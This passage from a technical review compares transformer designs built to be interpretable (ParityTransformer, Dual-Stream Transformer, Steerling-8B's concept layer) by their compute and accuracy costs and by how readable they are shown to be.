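The signs agree in four channels and differ in four, so the two directions are exactly perpendicular, and adding one feature doesn't look like adding a bit of the other. The real models have far more features than channels, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. But Mack and colleagues use a result from the theory of error-correcting codes to guarantee that they nearly are. With 2,048 channels, the method can produce about 4.2 million directions, and every pair is within three degrees of a right angle. (As an exception, the first 2,048 features in the list are simply the individual channels.)

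Before each layer of ordinary units, the model converts its channels into a few active features. The layer receives only these features, so it can't respond to information they leave out. Scoring millions of features for every token would be slow, so the model scores a first group and then only the features linked to the highest-scoring ones in that group.

The readability tests compared these features with ones extracted from an ordinary model after training. In three well-studied tasks, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to the ParityTransformer's features than to the extracted ones. But a language model's descriptions of the ParityTransformer's features were less accurate, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of extracted features.

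Mack and colleagues estimate that models with 1.3 billion weights need 8 to 14 times the usual training compute, but their measurements suggest that this range covers two model sizes. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Weights | Text for the ordinary model | Text for the ParityTransformer | Extra text | Extra time per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million | 2.13 billion tokens | 20 billion | 9.4 times | 1.47 times | about 14 times |
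| 1.3 billion | 3.0 billion tokens | 20 billion | 6.7 times | 1.22 times | about 8 times |

The extra compute needed for a readable design seems to fall as the model grows, but two sizes aren't enough to confirm this, and the comparison may create the trend by itself. A common rule of thumb is that training makes the best use of compute at about 20 tokens per weight. The small ordinary model got 10 tokens per weight, which is fairly close, while the small ParityTransformer got 98. A larger ParityTransformer could probably have reached the same loss with less compute, so the figure of 14 for the small size is likely too high. At the larger size, the ordinary model got only 2.3 tokens per weight. A smaller ordinary model trained on more text would probably have reached the same loss with less compute, so the figure of 8 for that size is likely too low. Both errors would make the extra compute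 appear to fall with size.

### Keeping attention heads apart

An attention layer usually has several heads that work side by side, each with its own share of the channels. Dense tables of weights then mix the heads together, which makes it hard to tell what each head contributes. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, restrict this mixing. They also split the model's running list of channels in two, so that attention layers write only to the first list and ordinary units only to the second.

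In the strictest version, the heads can't exchange anything through these tables, and the layers of ordinary units are divided in the same way. In a milder version, each head can receive the output of any other head multiplied by a single number. The models have six heads and 516 channels, so this replaces a table of 516 × 516 = 266,256 weights with one of 6 × 6 = 36, which is few enough for a person to read. In the last layers, some of these weights reach about 3.5, and one head exchanges information with most of the others.

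Of the four designs, only this one makes any of the weights themselves readable, but very few of them. With two such tables in each of six layers, the milder version has 432 readable weights out of more than 20 million. The tables that determine where each head attends stay dense in every version.

| Version | Test loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Free mixing | 2.42 | |
| Milder restriction, attention only | 2.48 | 2.5% |
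| Separate heads, attention only | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Separate heads and ordinary units | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The model in the first row already has the two separate lists. In another experiment, splitting the list raised the loss by about 3%. If that increase multiplies with the increase over the first row, the milder version's loss is about 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's, and the strictest version's is about 11% higher.

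Kerce and Fox have weaker evidence that the models are readable. The difference between the heads' attention patterns, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 with four heads to 0.85 with 16, while the loss fell slightly. But every model in that series had the milder restriction, so an ordinary transformer might show the same trend. In a direct comparison, one head in a model with separate heads correctly identified what a pronoun or description refers to 48% of the time, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the ordinary model. Heads with clear specialities should be easier to label, but nobody tested whether people could predict what these models do.

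Kerce and Fox tested only one model size, about 29 million weights (one description gives 23 million), and trained the models on school teaching materials. They warn that readable design may reduce accuracy more in larger models trained on more varied text.

### The case for a small, fixed cost

The most optimistic results come from Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model with named concepts. Madsen and colleagues insert a concept layer between the last layer of the network and the output. It splits the final list of channels, h, into three parts:

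$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers 33,732 named concepts, each with a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a trainable direction Kᵢ. The second sum covers 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The term ε is whatever the concepts do not account for. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one prediction.

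The output step only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible next token splits exactly into the same parts. If "orbit" has a score of 7, for example, a concept for space travel might contribute 4, an unnamed concept 2.2 and the leftover 0.8.

This design could add proportionally fewer weights as models grow, because the library of concepts stays the same. Doubling the number of channels roughly doubles the weights in the concept layer but quadruples those in each layer of the main network.

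| Main network | With the concept layer | Share in the concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million weights | 82.8 million | 89% |
| 401 million | 540 million | 26% |
| 5.7 billion | 6.0 billion | 5% |

The share is 4% in Steerling-8B, and by this arithmetic it would be under 1% in the largest models. A small model also had to label about 1.5 trillion tokens of text with concepts, which by a rough count took about 2% of the compute for training Steerling-8B.

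Besides adding weights, the concept layer might also make the main network worse. To check this, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the layer at several compute budgets, found the best model size for each budget, and fitted a curve to the losses. They did this for models that predict the next token and for diffusion models, such as Steerling-8B, which fill in missing tokens.

| Type of model | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, ordinary | With the concept layer |
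|---|---|---|
| Next token | 13% | 15% |
| Diffusion | 11% | 15% |

As models grew, the loss fell faster with the concept layer than without it in both cases, which suggests that the layer didn't do more harm at larger sizes. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer does a small amount of harm that stays fixed over three orders of magnitude of compute. Their measures of readability also improved with compute. Larger models detected concepts better, and with more training text, the concepts' directions matched their names better.

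Finally, they used the small models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. They predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, about 10% below the average of six open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those six models ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%.

### How far the scaling results reach

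The budgets in the scaling experiments run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.1 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 50, but the ordinary and concept models overlap over only about a factor of ten. A wider range has to include Steerling-8B, which has no ordinary counterpart trained on the same data. The prediction of its loss shows that concept models improve fairly smoothly with size, but not how much better an ordinary model would have been.

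The faster fall in loss is also not very reassuring, because the smallest models start with a handicap. The concept layer holds most of their weights, so they perform badly for their compute. This handicap shrinks as models grow, which makes the loss fall quickly and could hide a real accuracy penalty that grows with size. Madsen and colleagues mention the handicap as a likely reason for the steep curves. They also estimated the loss that each type of model would approach with unlimited size and data. For the diffusion models with concepts, the uncertainty range is about 0.1 to 2.5, far too wide to show whether a gap would remain.

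The benchmarks also can't isolate how much accuracy the readable design loses, because the other models had different training data. Some of the gap probably has nothing to do with concepts. Madsen and colleagues attribute part of it to their own training choices, such as hiding too many tokens and including too little mathematics and code. A later stage of training recovered much of the lost accuracy. But the gap was wider after they trained the model to follow instructions. The model then averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, about a quarter below the average of five similar models.

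It is also unclear how readable the concept layer is. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the scores by size, but this includes unnamed concepts. A language model rated how well each named concept matches the words it favours, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5. An early test gave more direct evidence. Strengthening a concept's direction inside the model brought the concept into the text more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did, but made the text much less fluent.

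### Are these costs comparable?

These designs have costs in different units: extra units, higher loss, more compute and lower benchmark scores. A rough conversion is possible for the higher losses. In the ordinary next-token models of Madsen and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060. Making up for a loss that is 2.5% higher would then take

$$1.025^{1/0.060} \approx 1.5$$

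times as much compute, and making up for 8% would take about 3.6 times as much. If one includes the cost of splitting the channels in Kerce and Fox's models, these figures rise to about 2.5 and 6. They are only approximate, because the exponent comes from other models and other text.

| Design | What becomes readable | Test of readability | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Transformer* | When each unit is active | Descriptions score 0.866, against 0.605 at equal loss | 5 layers, 16,384 units in each (8,192 in the model tested for readability) | 8 times as many units; roughly 3 to 6 times the arithmetic |
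| Kerce and Fox, milder version | What attention heads pass to one another | How distinct the heads are | 29 million weights | 2.5% higher loss; roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the compute |
| Kerce and Fox, strictest version | What each head does separately | How distinct the heads are | 29 million weights | 8% higher loss; roughly 4 to 6 times the compute |
| Mack and colleagues | Features that enter each layer of ordinary units | Edits, descriptions and other tests | 1.3 billion weights | 8 to 14 times the compute |
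| Madsen and colleagues | Concepts in the last step | Share of the score, match with words, steering | 8 billion weights | 4% of the weights; benchmarks about 10% below models with 2 to 16 times the compute |
| Weight sparsity, for reference | Single weights and connections | Circuit size | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |

The designs that need less compute generally make less of the calculation readable. Steerling-8B has a readable last step, the ParityTransformer has readable inputs to many of its layers, and weight sparsity aims to make every connection readable. One would expect this pattern if readability takes a lot of compute, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the designs also differ in size, training text and the skill that went into them. Part of the reason weight sparsity needs so much compute is that chips can't skip scattered zeros,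 which has nothing to do with whether readable solutions exist.

The four studies differ even more in their tests of readability than in their costs. A description can correctly predict when a unit is active without explaining what the unit does to the output. Similarly, a match between a concept and the words it makes more likely doesn't show how the network detected the concept. None of the four studies tested whether someone who had read the model could predict its mistakes on unfamiliar text, as Gao and colleagues did with the bracket counter.

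Adding a concept layer with little loss of performance therefore doesn't show that a network can have simple weights with little loss. The rest of the network stays dense, and the concept layer doesn't restrict it much. Because the leftover ε makes the three parts add up to exactly the original h, the output step receives the same numbers as it would without the layer. Training pushes the model somewhat towards using its concepts, for example by sometimes switching ε off, but the network can always send information around them. In their survey, Gao, Meng and colleagues describe designs with such side channels as gaining ability while their explanations match the calculation less closely.

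Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the leftover term, ε, so that everything had to pass through the concepts. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, test loss was much worse from the start and never recovered. On a benchmark of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, accuracy reached about 31% instead of 36%. Since guessing gets 25%, the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. They decided that this loss was too large and kept ε. Performance therefore fell substantially once the model could no longer bypass the concepts, even though the restriction applied only to the last step and the model had formed most of the concepts itself.
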